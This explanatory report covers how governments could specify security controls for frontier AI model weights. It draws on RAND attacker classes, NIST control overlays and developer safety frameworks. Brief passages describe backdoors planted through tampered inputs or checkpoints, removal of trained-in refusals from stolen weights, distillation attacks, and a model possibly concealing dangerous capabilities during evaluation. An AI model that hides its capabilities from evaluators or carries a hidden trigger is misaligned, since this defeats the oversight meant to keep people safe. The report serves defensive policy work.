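# Security controls for advanced AI models: what governments could specify, and why international frameworks rarely do

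## What has to be protected, and what a security control is

Security controls for AI models are the safeguards a developer uses to keep people from stealing its models, tampering with them or knocking them out of service. They include encryption, locked server rooms and background checks on staff. The models at issue are frontier models, which the British defence think tank RUSI defines in *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) as general-purpose models at the cutting edge of capability. Private companies build most of them and have their own commercial reasons to keep them safe. The public has a stake too, because the risks from future models may rise to national security significance, as the American research organisation RAND argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Governments now ask for security in many documents, but mostly in general terms. Writing requirements that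 a company can follow and an inspector can check starts with identifying what needs protecting.

### Model weights

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called model weights, together with instructions for combining them. To run the model, a computer converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them with the weights, and produces a prediction of the next piece of text. The weights start out more or less random, so an untrained model produces gibberish. Training means running enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusting the weights to make its predictions slightly better. What the trained model can do depends on the final values of the weights.

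Finding those values is the expensive part. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Running a finished model costs very little by comparison. RAND estimated under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words (a token is a word or a piece of one). On those figures, which are now dated, the cost of training GPT-4 would have paid for roughly 12 trillion words of output. Someone who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model.

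A thief also needs the architecture, meaning the instructions for combining the numbers. RAND did not consider this much of an obstacle, because the architecture is a small piece of information, many engineers have to know it, and a person who holds the weights may be able to infer it from their structure. The thief can then run the model without the developer. A company that offers its model as an online service can watch for misuse, block requests and close accounts, but these safeguards are in the software around the model and are not copied with the weights. Refusals that the developer has trained into the weights are copied, though the thief can remove them with further training. No one can recall a copy once it is taken. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about models from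 Meta and Mistral.

Unlike many valuable secrets, weights can't be kept in a safe while the model is in use. A developer with customers has to load them onto many machines and keep them there around the clock. Training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and research into how the network works inside also need direct access to the weights, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from the large AI companies. Encryption protects the weights on a disk or on their way down a cable, but the chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them, so they exist in readable form somewhere in the building.

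Two features of model weights make them easier to protect. The files run to terabytes, so an unauthorised copy is slower to move and easier to notice. Hardly anyone who uses a model needs to read its weights, because an interface can return answers without exposing them. For such reasons, RAND judged weights easier to protect than the architecture or the training data. They are easier to guard than an idea that dozens of researchers remember, though harder than a recipe in a vault.

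### The other assets

Even if a company secured its model weights perfectly, attackers could still steal or tamper with other valuable assets. Thiergart and colleagues list three kinds of critical assets: the models themselves, the research and software that could help an adversary build comparable ones, and the models' inputs and outputs. Research and software leak in different ways, so it makes sense to separate them. The four assets are then weights, development environments, algorithmic insights, and inputs and outputs.

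The development environment is the code, build systems, computers, test environments and accounts that a company uses to train, test and run its models. An intruder there may find a way to reach the weights, or may secretly change what the company is building without stealing anything.

Algorithmic insights are techniques and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its later behaviour. A spy who had obtained the method before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have used it to improve every model trained afterwards. The spy would have needed computers, data and engineers to exploit it, whereas stolen weights are usable at once. The advantage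 from stolen insights can still be large. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Insights also can't be protected by securing a single file, because one training recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and in the memory of the people who devised it. Participants in a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought some of the most important insights could leak through an overheard phone call.

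Inputs are the training data, prompts and code that go into a model. An attacker who controls some of them may be able to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue triggers. Outputs are the model's answers, which a competitor can use to train an imitation.

### Three ways to fail

Security engineers classify harm to any of these assets by which of three aims it defeats. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot learn or copy the asset, and it fails when someone steals the weights. Integrity means that nobody can change the asset without permission. It fails if an attacker alters a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from partway through training, so that the finished model misbehaves when it receives a chosen trigger. Availability means that the asset works when its owner needs it. It fails if an attacker deletes every checkpoint of a long training run, even if the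 attacker learns nothing from them.

A specification has to name the aim, because a control that serves one aim may do nothing for another. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND guide to safeguards for each phase of an AI system's life, recommends checking weights with hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file. A hash reveals that someone has changed the file but does not hinder copying. The guide also recommends regular backups, which serve availability but make confidentiality somewhat harder to protect, since each backup is one more copy to guard. Its control table nevertheless lists model theft among the threats that backups mitigate.

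Most of the detailed work so far concerns confidentiality. RAND's 2024 study set aside integrity and availability, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss them only where they are relevant to leaks. Thiergart and colleagues aim to cover all three. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a review of existing standards by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, found that the field has no common vocabulary for events such as weight theft, checkpoint manipulation and sabotage of training runs. This is a practical problem for anyone drafting a duty to report them.

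### Theft, distillation and published weights

Talk of stolen models often refers to distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one, rather than to the copying of a file. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but they dispute whether others may do so without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, widened the charge to six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). China has publicly rejected such claims, according to Tom's Hardware's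 *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

Whether or not the particular accusations are true, distillation works differently from theft and calls for different defences. The distiller never touches the original weights. It trains a new set that imitates the original model as far as the collected answers allow, and it still has to pay for that training, though much less than the first developer did. The three agencies advise companies to look for abnormal patterns of use, to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, and to share intelligence about suspicious accounts. These measures would not stop an intruder from copying the weights, and encrypting the weights does not stop a distiller who signs up as a customer, or who buys logs of other people's conversations, as Tom's Hardware reports that foreign actors have done.

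American policy language blurs the line between stealing a model's weights and distilling from its outputs. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the think tank IAPS, assesses the proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 as a measure against distillation. A drafter does better to write separate rules for access to the weights and for accounts and outputs. The two rules overlap only on a company's internal store of a model's outputs. That store is worth stealing because a thief could distil from it, and ordinary security controls can protect it.

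Some developers, including many of the leading Chinese companies, publish their weights for anyone to download. Once weights are public, RAND noted, there is no longer any value in securing particular copies. A business that runs a downloaded model still has reason to check that nobody has tampered with its copy, so integrity and availability still matter to it, but confidentiality does not. Whether to publish is a separate question, which the developer has to settle beforehand because publication can't be reversed.

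### What specifying means

A security control is a specific technical, physical or organisational safeguard that someone can put in place and someone else can check. Documents vary widely in how specifically they describe controls. The G7 group of large democracies, in its code of conduct for AI developers, asks for "robust security controls". Control MW.ACA-1 in RAND's guide reads: "Encrypt model weights and restrict access to authorized personnel only." Thiergart and colleagues specify equipment. Where a line joins two facilities on the protected network, they require a pair of network encryptors, devices that scramble all the traffic on the line, from different suppliers and validated to at least FIPS 140-3 Level 3.

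| Statement | What it settles | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| "Robust security controls" | That there should be some | Which assets, which measures, how strong, against whom |
| MW.ACA-1 | The asset (weights) and two measures | The type of encryption, who holds the keys, how many people to authorise |
| Encryptor rule | The device, how many, the minimum grade and the test behind the grade | The make and much of the configuration |

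Two companies with entirely different arrangements could both truthfully claim that their controls are robust. Under MW.ACA-1, an inspector can look for an encrypted file and a list of names, but a company that authorised its entire staff would still comply with the wording. The encryptor rule gives companies much less leeway. FIPS 140-3 is the United States government's standard for cryptographic equipment. It has four levels, and validation means that an accredited laboratory has tested the device. An inspector can count the encryptors, read the suppliers' names and look up the certificates.

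Physical measures can be just as exact. Computer equipment gives off faint radio signals from which a well-equipped spy can extract information. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require shielded racks for the machines that process the most sensitive models, with an attenuation of 100 decibels from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. Decibels are logarithmic. If $P_{\text{in}}$ is the power of a signal without the shield and $P_{\text{out}}$ the power that gets through, then

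$$10 \log_{10}\left(\frac{P_{\text{in}}}{P_{\text{out}}}\right) = 100,$$

so the rack may let through one part in ten billion. An engineer with a transmitter and a receiver can measure whether it does.

A checkable rule can still be insufficient. Encryptors protect a cable but don't help against an employee with legitimate access. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether long-distance links can withstand attacks by the most capable states, even with several validated encryptors in a row. Their draft is also less specific in places. They tell companies to test "a sample" of AI chips before acceptance, to confirm among other things that the chips reject unsigned code, but don't say how large the sample should be or how many failures should lead a company to reject the delivery.

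### Catalogues, blanks and overlays

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, maintains a catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, that drafters can use instead of inventing each control themselves. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) explains that United States federal departments generally select the controls for their own information systems from this catalogue. It sorts controls into families such as access control and personnel security, and each control has a code, a short text and a discussion of its purpose.

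NIST left blanks in many of these texts because one catalogue has to serve very different organisations. Control AC-3(2), for example, requires dual authorisation, meaning that two people must approve a sensitive action. Its text begins "Enforce dual authorization for", followed by a blank where the organisation enters the commands or actions it chooses. An organisation that entered a single trivial command would technically comply. Much of specifying a control is therefore deciding what goes in the blanks, and whether the company fills them in or a regulator does so on its behalf.

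An overlay adapts the catalogue to one use. According to NIST, the overlay's author selects controls, modifies them where the risks are unusual, adds guidance and can set values that the catalogue leaves blank. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is an overlay. The catalogue's control on personnel screening, PS-3, leaves open how often to screen people again; the draft sets the interval at 18 months for the least sensitive posts and 13 months for the most sensitive. The catalogue also leaves open where to put access vestibules, which are small lobbies with two interlocking doors that stop one person from slipping in behind another. The draft specifies every entrance to and exit from the secure zones.

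The draft leaves other blanks empty. For dual authorisation, it advises emphasising operations that involve the protected models or their encryption keys, and requires a person with the highest internal clearance to take part in any operation on weights, but it leaves the list of commands to the company. Readers can judge how demanding an overlay is by checking each blank, since a control that appears in the document may still not require anything specific.

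No official overlay for frontier developers exists yet. In 2025, NIST began a project to write five overlays for AI, including one for AI developers that is meant to cover model weights. The project's page is now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, after an executive order told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The most advanced document listed there is an annotated outline from January 2026, which deals with predictive AI. The finished overlays will be voluntary. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues has no legal force either, and it covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, AI companies and data centre operators currently either treat their facilities like conventional data centres or improvise their own control sets.

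## Deciding which attackers to stop and which models to cover

Whether a security control is good enough depends on the attacker. Installing software updates promptly stops an amateur who relies on published flaws, but not a spy service that has recruited an employee. Anyone writing a specification therefore has to choose an attacker before choosing controls, and then decide which models justify protection against that attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND study (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024), provides a method for choosing the attacker, and companies and later drafters have borrowed its vocabulary.

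### Five classes of attacker

Nevo and colleagues classify attacks by operational capacity (OC), meaning the people, time, money and existing access behind a single operation. Because the class describes the operation, one group can appear in several classes. An experienced gang that sends the same crude attack to thousands of companies counts as OC1 for that campaign, and a major power runs a few OC5 operations alongside many at OC4. Each class includes all the capabilities of the classes below it.

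| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical cases | Feasible attack vectors, of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | 10 |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | 15 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 29 |
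| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Ordinary operations of many intelligence agencies | 37 |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | 38 |

The last column counts the attack methods that experts gave more than a 20 per cent chance of working. The largest jump is from OC2 to OC3, where the number nearly doubles. Many of the added methods are technical, such as wiretaps and exploiting flaws in the access control system, but the scores for bribery and blackmail rise the most, from the lowest band to 60 to 80 per cent.

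OC3 covers both a gang of ten professionals working from outside and an insider, perhaps a senior researcher, who has little money or hacking skill but already has access to sensitive systems. Nevo and colleagues grouped them because a robust defence against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. OC4 attackers have powers that criminals can't buy, including legal cover and the ability to intercept traffic on communications networks. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

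### From attack vectors to security levels

The 38 attack vectors range from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the site. They fall into nine categories: running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing it, attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks (wiretaps, for example), physical access, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence. Nevo and colleagues included a vector if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret.

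RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security and 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, to estimate how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each attack vector. The experts scored each combination from 1 to 5, where 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5, for more than 80 per cent. RAND showed the experts its tentative scores, collected objections and held workshops where they could argue with one another.

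The experts estimated the chance that one operation of a given class would succeed against an average technology company with basic protection. An operation counted as a success if it got the attacker closer to the weights, even without reaching them. Taking over a random office laptop with no useful permissions didn't count. Where a vector targets a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed that the company had that defence.

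RAND derived the five security levels (SL) from these scores. Each level should stop the attacker class of the same number, and a safeguard against a vector is included from the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector. RAND then adjusted the lists of safeguards in consultation with experts, partly to add redundancy. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. RAND also promises less at the highest level. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" OC3 attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the highest-priority state operations.

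Three vectors illustrate how much the choice of attacker changes the controls.

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaws in software that nobody has updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Side channels, such as leaked radio signals | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Every attacker can exploit old software, so every level requires updates, and higher levels only require them more often. The break-in at LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program's supplier had patched the flaw more than two years earlier.

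SL2 leaves out insiders altogether, including employees who take bribes, even though RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. To reach SL3, a company has to set up an insider-threat programme, cut the number of people with access to the weights, and require several people to authorise sensitive actions. SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity, and at SL5 nobody enters the most sensitive areas unsupervised.

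Side channels matter only when the attacker is a state. SL4 protects stored weights against eavesdropping and the simplest attempts to read stray signals, and SL5 adds countermeasures such as injected noise and artificial delays. If a rule required a company aiming for SL3 to install shielded racks, the company would be paying to prevent an attack that the adversary it chose to defend against probably can't carry out.

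The asset matters as well as the attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same five attacker classes to algorithmic insights and identified 44 attack vectors. The experts gave every human intelligence vector against weights the lowest score at OC1 and OC2, but rated such threats to insights highly feasible for all five classes, since even an amateur can overhear a conversation or befriend a former employee. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore allow a company to choose different security levels for different assets, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

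An inspector couldn't enforce a law that simply required "SL3", because the level is defined by whether a system would defeat ten professionals who spent months attacking it, and no one can observe that directly. RAND's accompanying lists of measures are easier to inspect, but RAND describes them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Separate projects have since drafted control sets for SL3 and SL5.

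### How much weight the scores can bear

The scores are approximate. RAND calls them a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion, because some experts gave ranges or comments that could not be averaged. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. They largely agreed about digital attacks and about OC1 to OC3. They disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5, and about physical access, suppliers and human intelligence, which are the areas where a drafter most needs guidance on states. They mostly agreed that nobody knew the right scores for the AI-specific vectors. The study also gives inconsistent counts of the vectors open only to states, with eight in the text, nine in the table of scores and "about a dozen" in the summary.

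RAND thought the errors were probably underestimates of the threat. Experts can't score methods they haven't heard of, and capable states have sometimes used new methods for years before anyone else discovered them. Estimates of an attack's cost can also mislead. Buying or developing a way into a popular web browser might cost $500,000, but a state that already has one can reuse it at very little extra cost.

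Readers can also misjudge the low scores. Each score describes one operation, and attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

An attack vector with a 10 per cent chance of success scores 1, which is below RAND's threshold for feasibility. Ten attempts would have about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, so a drafter who expects repeated attacks should not ignore a vector just because it scores 1.

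### What known break-ins show

There is little public evidence about the theft of model weights. Models from Meta and Mistral reportedly leaked, but neither leak is a documented break-in by a foreign state. There is more evidence about attacks on related assets, such as trade secrets, source code and employees' devices. In Operation Aurora, attackers sent deceptive messages to chosen employees (targeted phishing) to compromise trade secrets at Google and other leading American companies, and gained the ability to alter Google's source code. In 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ stole source code from Microsoft. Attackers have also infected the iPhones of staff at the security company Kaspersky.

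Several of these attacks began with a person or a neglected device. That supports starting with the controls of SL1 to SL3, because even an attacker with better methods has no reason to use them if a phishing message would work. It also means a company can't judge its exposure by the security of its weight servers alone.

States may still have tried harder methods. State-backed intruders typically remain inside a network for years before anyone notices, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew about had never become public. The public record therefore over-represents clumsy attackers. Public reports can establish that a method works, but a lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody uses it.

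### Whether a company can withstand a determined state

Some of RAND's experts thought that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. History supports their view, since American intelligence agencies, the Iranian nuclear programme and American nuclear power plants have all suffered serious breaches. Most AI companies are less used to secrecy than any of these. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers. RAND itself concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that no one could protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers. Other experts considered the SL3 measures sufficient against all attackers.

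Security measures against states can be worth the money even without guaranteeing protection, because they make attacks harder and less likely to succeed. According to RAND, a leading cyber power can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A company that can defeat OC4 operations forces the state to use one of its few OC5 operations, which it then can't use for anything else.

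Layers of defence reduce an attacker's chance of success in a similar way. Suppose an attacker has an even chance of getting through each layer and the layers fail independently. The chance of getting through all $k$ layers in one attempt is then $(1/2)^k$, which is one in four for two layers, one in 16 for four and one in 256 for eight. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 94 per cent with two layers, 48 per cent with four and 4 per cent with eight. The even chance is only an illustrative assumption, but the pattern explains why RAND doubles the number of layers at each of the top two levels.

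The calculation can fail in two ways. Real layers often share a supplier, an administrator or a piece of software, so one failure defeats several at once. An attacker can also go around the layers. If a researcher has left a second copy of the weights on a poorly protected machine, eight layers around the first copy make no difference. RAND makes the same point about whole categories of attack, noting that extra spending on software security doesn't make up for an unguarded door.

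Raising an attacker's costs also deters theft only if those costs approach the value of the model. The budget RAND assigns to an OC4 operation, up to $10 million, is about an eighth of the reported cost of training GPT-4. On that crude comparison, stealing such a model would have been worthwhile even after several failed attempts. An OC5 budget of $1 billion exceeds the training cost of either of the 2023 models that RAND cites, but a state seeking a military or scientific advantage may not judge a model's value by its training cost.

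Despite this dispute, a drafter can require SL3 measures with reasonable confidence about what they will achieve, because experts differed only over details. The drafter can also require SL4 measures to lower risk, while admitting that nobody can promise the result. For SL5, the sensible requirement today is preparation. RAND estimated that some of the necessary measures might take five years to develop and deploy, and thought that companies would probably need help from the national security community. RAND also assumed that the thief would be foreign. Protecting a model is much harder for a company whose own government is prepared to use its legal and physical power at home to take it.

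### Which models the rule should cover

Strong security is expensive and slows research, so few people would impose SL4 on every chatbot. A rule needs a trigger that determines which models it covers, and drafters have four main candidates.

Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model, is the most convenient. A company can estimate it before training starts, which leaves time to prepare, and an auditor can check it against the number of chips and the hours they ran. The drawback is that a fixed limit goes out of date. If the eight-month halving described earlier continues, and a model at the limit needs compute $C$ today, then a model of equal ability will need

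$$C \times 2^{-t/8}$$

after $t$ months. At that rate, a developer could match it two years later with an eighth of the compute and stay well outside the rule. Lowering the limit each year would keep pace with the dangerous models, but it would also bring in more and more ordinary ones. Distillation makes the problem worse, because a small model can acquire abilities that another company paid to develop.

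Tested capability is closer than training compute to the actual reason for protecting a model. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, its weights need guarding however little compute went into it. But a company can run a full set of tests only once it has a model to test, and by then the weights are already on its servers. Tests may also miss abilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) mentions the possibility that a model conceals a dangerous capability during evaluation. Finally, someone has to decide which score counts as dangerous, and a developer making that decision has an interest in the outcome.

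A threshold based on developer revenue is simple to audit and spares small firms requirements they couldn't meet. But revenue measures ability to pay and is only weakly related to danger. The threshold would miss a laboratory with billions from investors and no product yet, and might miss a company that uses its model only internally. Revenue works better as a second condition than as the only one, because it can then exempt small firms that exceed some other limit by accident.

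Under official designation, an authority names the models or companies covered. The authority can consider facts that no formula anticipates, including secret intelligence about who is trying to steal what. But designation depends on the authority knowing that a model exists, which is a serious weakness for models that companies use internally before release. It can also be slow and open to lobbying, and a company that doesn't know whether it will be named has little reason to start work on a new building.

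The triggers fail at different times, so combining them works better than relying on one. Planned compute can bring a model under basic controls before training begins, and test results can then raise or lower the level. An authority can also have the power to add a model that both have missed. RAND suggests something close to the first step, that security measures could apply by default to potentially risky models that no one has yet assessed. The default matters because a company that overprotects a harmless model loses some money and convenience but can quickly relax the controls, whereas it can't retrieve a dangerous model once someone has copied it.

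### How developers tie security to capability

Several frontier developers have published frameworks that promise stronger safeguards when their models reach certain levels of ability, called capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) shows how this idea works and where it becomes vague. It lists four thresholds and, for each, gives Anthropic's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another.

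The lowest threshold in Anthropic's policy covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic promises to maintain its "ASL-3" protections, which include filters on dangerous requests, tests by outside hackers and security controls that the policy doesn't list. Anthropic recommends that the industry take precautions against opportunistic theft of model weights, such as central control over software updates and third-party applications.

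At the next threshold, a model could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind. For models at this threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic itself commits to protections at least as strong as ASL-3, extended to more kinds of misuse.

Anthropic gives the same SL4 recommendation for models that could automate AI research, the most precisely defined of the thresholds. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider it crossed if AI progress reached double its normal rate, with two years of progress in one, and automation had plausibly caused much of the increase. If effective training scale normally grows ninefold in a year, the doubled rate is $9^2$, or 81-fold.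 In its own column for this threshold, Anthropic promises "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers and comprehensive monitoring of its development work, but specifies no RAND level. For the remaining threshold, which concerns AI systems that might themselves sabotage important work, the measures are mainly internal monitoring and restrictions.

The security level Anthropic recommends also depends on politics. Anthropic would set it according to the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Companies or states inside such a regime would not have to guard against theft by one another, so a treaty could lower the security level a model needs without any change to the model.

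The gap between the two columns is deliberate. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions of the policy presented some of these industry-wide recommendations as things Anthropic would do alone. Anthropic now argues that if a careful developer stops to improve its safeguards while others carry on, the world may be less safe, because the least careful companies would then set the pace of development. It promises to stay in line with the recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This argument has some force for pausing training, but it is weaker for locks and background checks, which protect a company's weights whether or not its competitors use them, although competitors that don't will save money. For a regulator, this means that SL4 in this document is a recommendation, and only a common rule would make it a duty. The document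 also changes often, with five versions between February and July 2026.

Vague thresholds are common across the industry. In December 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite, Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A framework that combined the developers' best practices on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

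Stelling and colleagues wanted companies to pair a measurable indicator of risk, such as a model's score on a test of biological knowledge, with a measurable indicator of control, such as a security level that the company must have reached by the time the model gets that score. A company that can't meet the required level of control should pause. The median score on the part of the assessment that covers these thresholds was 17 per cent. Combining the best practices of all twelve companies would raise the score to only 39 per cent, the lowest such figure among the four parts. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how anyone would measure severity, and companies tended to promise to develop safeguards later instead of naming them in advance.

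Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a company with excellent security and a short document would get a low percentage. They also acknowledge that the scoring involves subjective judgement. But the low scores are still informative for a regulator who hopes to enforce these frameworks, because the regulator has only the documents to work with. If a company has promised to do something "as appropriate", it is very hard to show that the company broke its promise.

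### How long protection is worth its cost

Stealing a model brings little advantage once anyone can download an equally capable one. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, were about four months behind the frontier. If that lag applied to every ability, a thief who stole a model on the day of its release would have it about four months before an open-weight equivalent became available. RAND therefore lists the availability of comparable capabilities elsewhere as one consideration in choosing a security level.

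Open publication is part of a more general process by which AI capabilities become cheaper to reproduce. Sytsma (2026) observes in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND analysis, that once someone has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as chips and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. In his model, the falling cost steadily increases the number of actors for whom the capability is worth acquiring. On this view, securing a particular model delays the spread of its capabilities, and the delay gets shorter as imitation gets cheaper.

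The fair way to judge an SL4 facility is to compare its yearly cost with the value of keeping rivals and criminals several months behind throughout the year. The buildings take years to plan and a single model's lead lasts four months, so SL4 could look like a poor investment if judged on one model. But a developer that keeps releasing better models always has something inside the facility that nobody else can download, so the facility protects the developer's lead for as long as it operates.

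How much those months matter depends on the attacker. A fraudster who wants a better writing assistant can wait for the open version, so stealing the model early makes little difference to the public. Four months matter more to defenders who need to fix software before criminals obtain a model that can find the flaws. They may matter most when the thief is a state and the model can speed up AI research, because the state could use the time to build a better model. A spy can also gain more time by stealing a model before its release. If a company uses a model internally for three months before publishing anything about it, a spy who copies it at the start gains seven months, assuming the same four-month wait for an open version.

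Better security would also lengthen the lag if some open developers catch up partly through distillation or stolen techniques. The average lag across general abilities may be a poor guide to the lag for a particular dangerous ability, since an open developer might remove that ability before publishing its model or never have developed it.

A specification can allow for this with an exit rule that moves a model to a lower security level when its weights no longer give a thief anything new. The test should compare the model with published ones on the capability that triggered the protection, rather than on overall performance. It should also cover what the weights could reveal about how the company made them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can expose some of the algorithmic innovations behind them, and a company may still be using those in its next model.

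## Controls on model weights

A company stores a model's weights, moves them between machines, loads them onto chips and uses them to answer requests. Different attacks work at each step, so controls at one step are not enough. Encrypting a disk, for example, doesn't stop an intruder on the server from copying the weights once the server has decrypted them.

A drafter who has chosen SL3 can start from the 262 controls proposed in RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026), which are adapted from NIST SP 800-53 to protect weights against organised cybercrime and insiders. They address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, close to the 29 that its experts rated feasible for OC3 attackers in 2024. RAND designed the set so that a company could introduce it step by step within six to 12 months. This suggests that a regulator could set a deadline of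 about a year for SL3, although the timeline is a design aim rather than a record of how long any company took.

The number of controls is a poor measure of security, because one control may be a single setting and another a whole programme. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, which explains the safeguards the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, reports more than 100 controls against a similar attacker. The values that fill the blanks in the controls matter more than the number of controls. The draft SL5 overlay by Thiergart and colleagues fills in several blanks that concern weights. It relies heavily on weight enclaves, which are isolated parts of a network that hold the systems with direct access to the weights.

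| Control in the NIST catalogue | What the catalogue leaves blank | What the SL5 draft enters |
|---|---|---|
| SC-28(3), storage of encryption keys | The safeguard that protects the keys | A hardware-protected key store |
| IA-3, identification of devices | Which devices must prove their identity before connecting | AI chips in weight enclaves, for every type of connection |
| SI-7(15), authentication of code | Which software needs a verified signature | All code that runs on AI chips in weight enclaves |
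| SC-7(21), isolation | Which systems to isolate, and for what work | Weight enclaves, for training, running, fine-tuning and studying protected models |
| CM-7(5), authorised software | How often to review the list of permitted programs | Nothing |
| SC-7(10), preventing unauthorised copying out | How often to test whether data can get out | Nothing |

A company has to choose its own values for the last two, and could comply with the wording by testing once a decade.

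### Stored weights

A company has to know where its weights are before it can protect them. A register of copies lists every copy, including checkpoints and backups, with the machine that holds it, the person responsible and the date for deleting it. This helps prevent the company from forgetting a copy on a poorly guarded machine, where a thief could take it and avoid every other control. The register costs little beyond staff time. It fails when somebody makes a copy without recording it, so the company also needs automatic searches for very large files and a rule about where copies may be stored. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* includes such a rule: "Store weights on secure servers, not local devices."

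Encryption protects against the theft of a disk or a backup, since the thief can't read the file without the key. But the key then has to be guarded instead of a terabyte of weights, and at perhaps 32 bytes it is short enough for an intruder to write on a slip of paper. The usual answer is to keep the key in hardware that decrypts data on request and never reveals the key. RAND recommends "hardware-based encryption" for stored weights but doesn't name an algorithm or a grade of hardware. Thiergart and colleagues would require each AI chip in an enclave to have its own secure component for keys, and would bar the chip's host computer from accessing that component.

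Encryption costs little to run, although a company that loses its keys permanently loses access to its model. The more serious weakness is that an attacker may not need the key. An intruder who takes over the program that loads the model can have the hardware decrypt the file, as the program routinely does.

Least-privilege access reduces the number of accounts an intruder could use to obtain the weights. Each person and program gets only the permissions their work requires, and most staff of an AI company don't need to read weights. A stolen password therefore usually doesn't give access to them. The control slows researchers down, because they have to wait for approval. It also tends to weaken over time, because people keep old permissions when they change jobs, and it doesn't protect against an administrator who can grant himself permissions. An inspector should therefore ask how many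 people can change the access list, as well as how many are on it.

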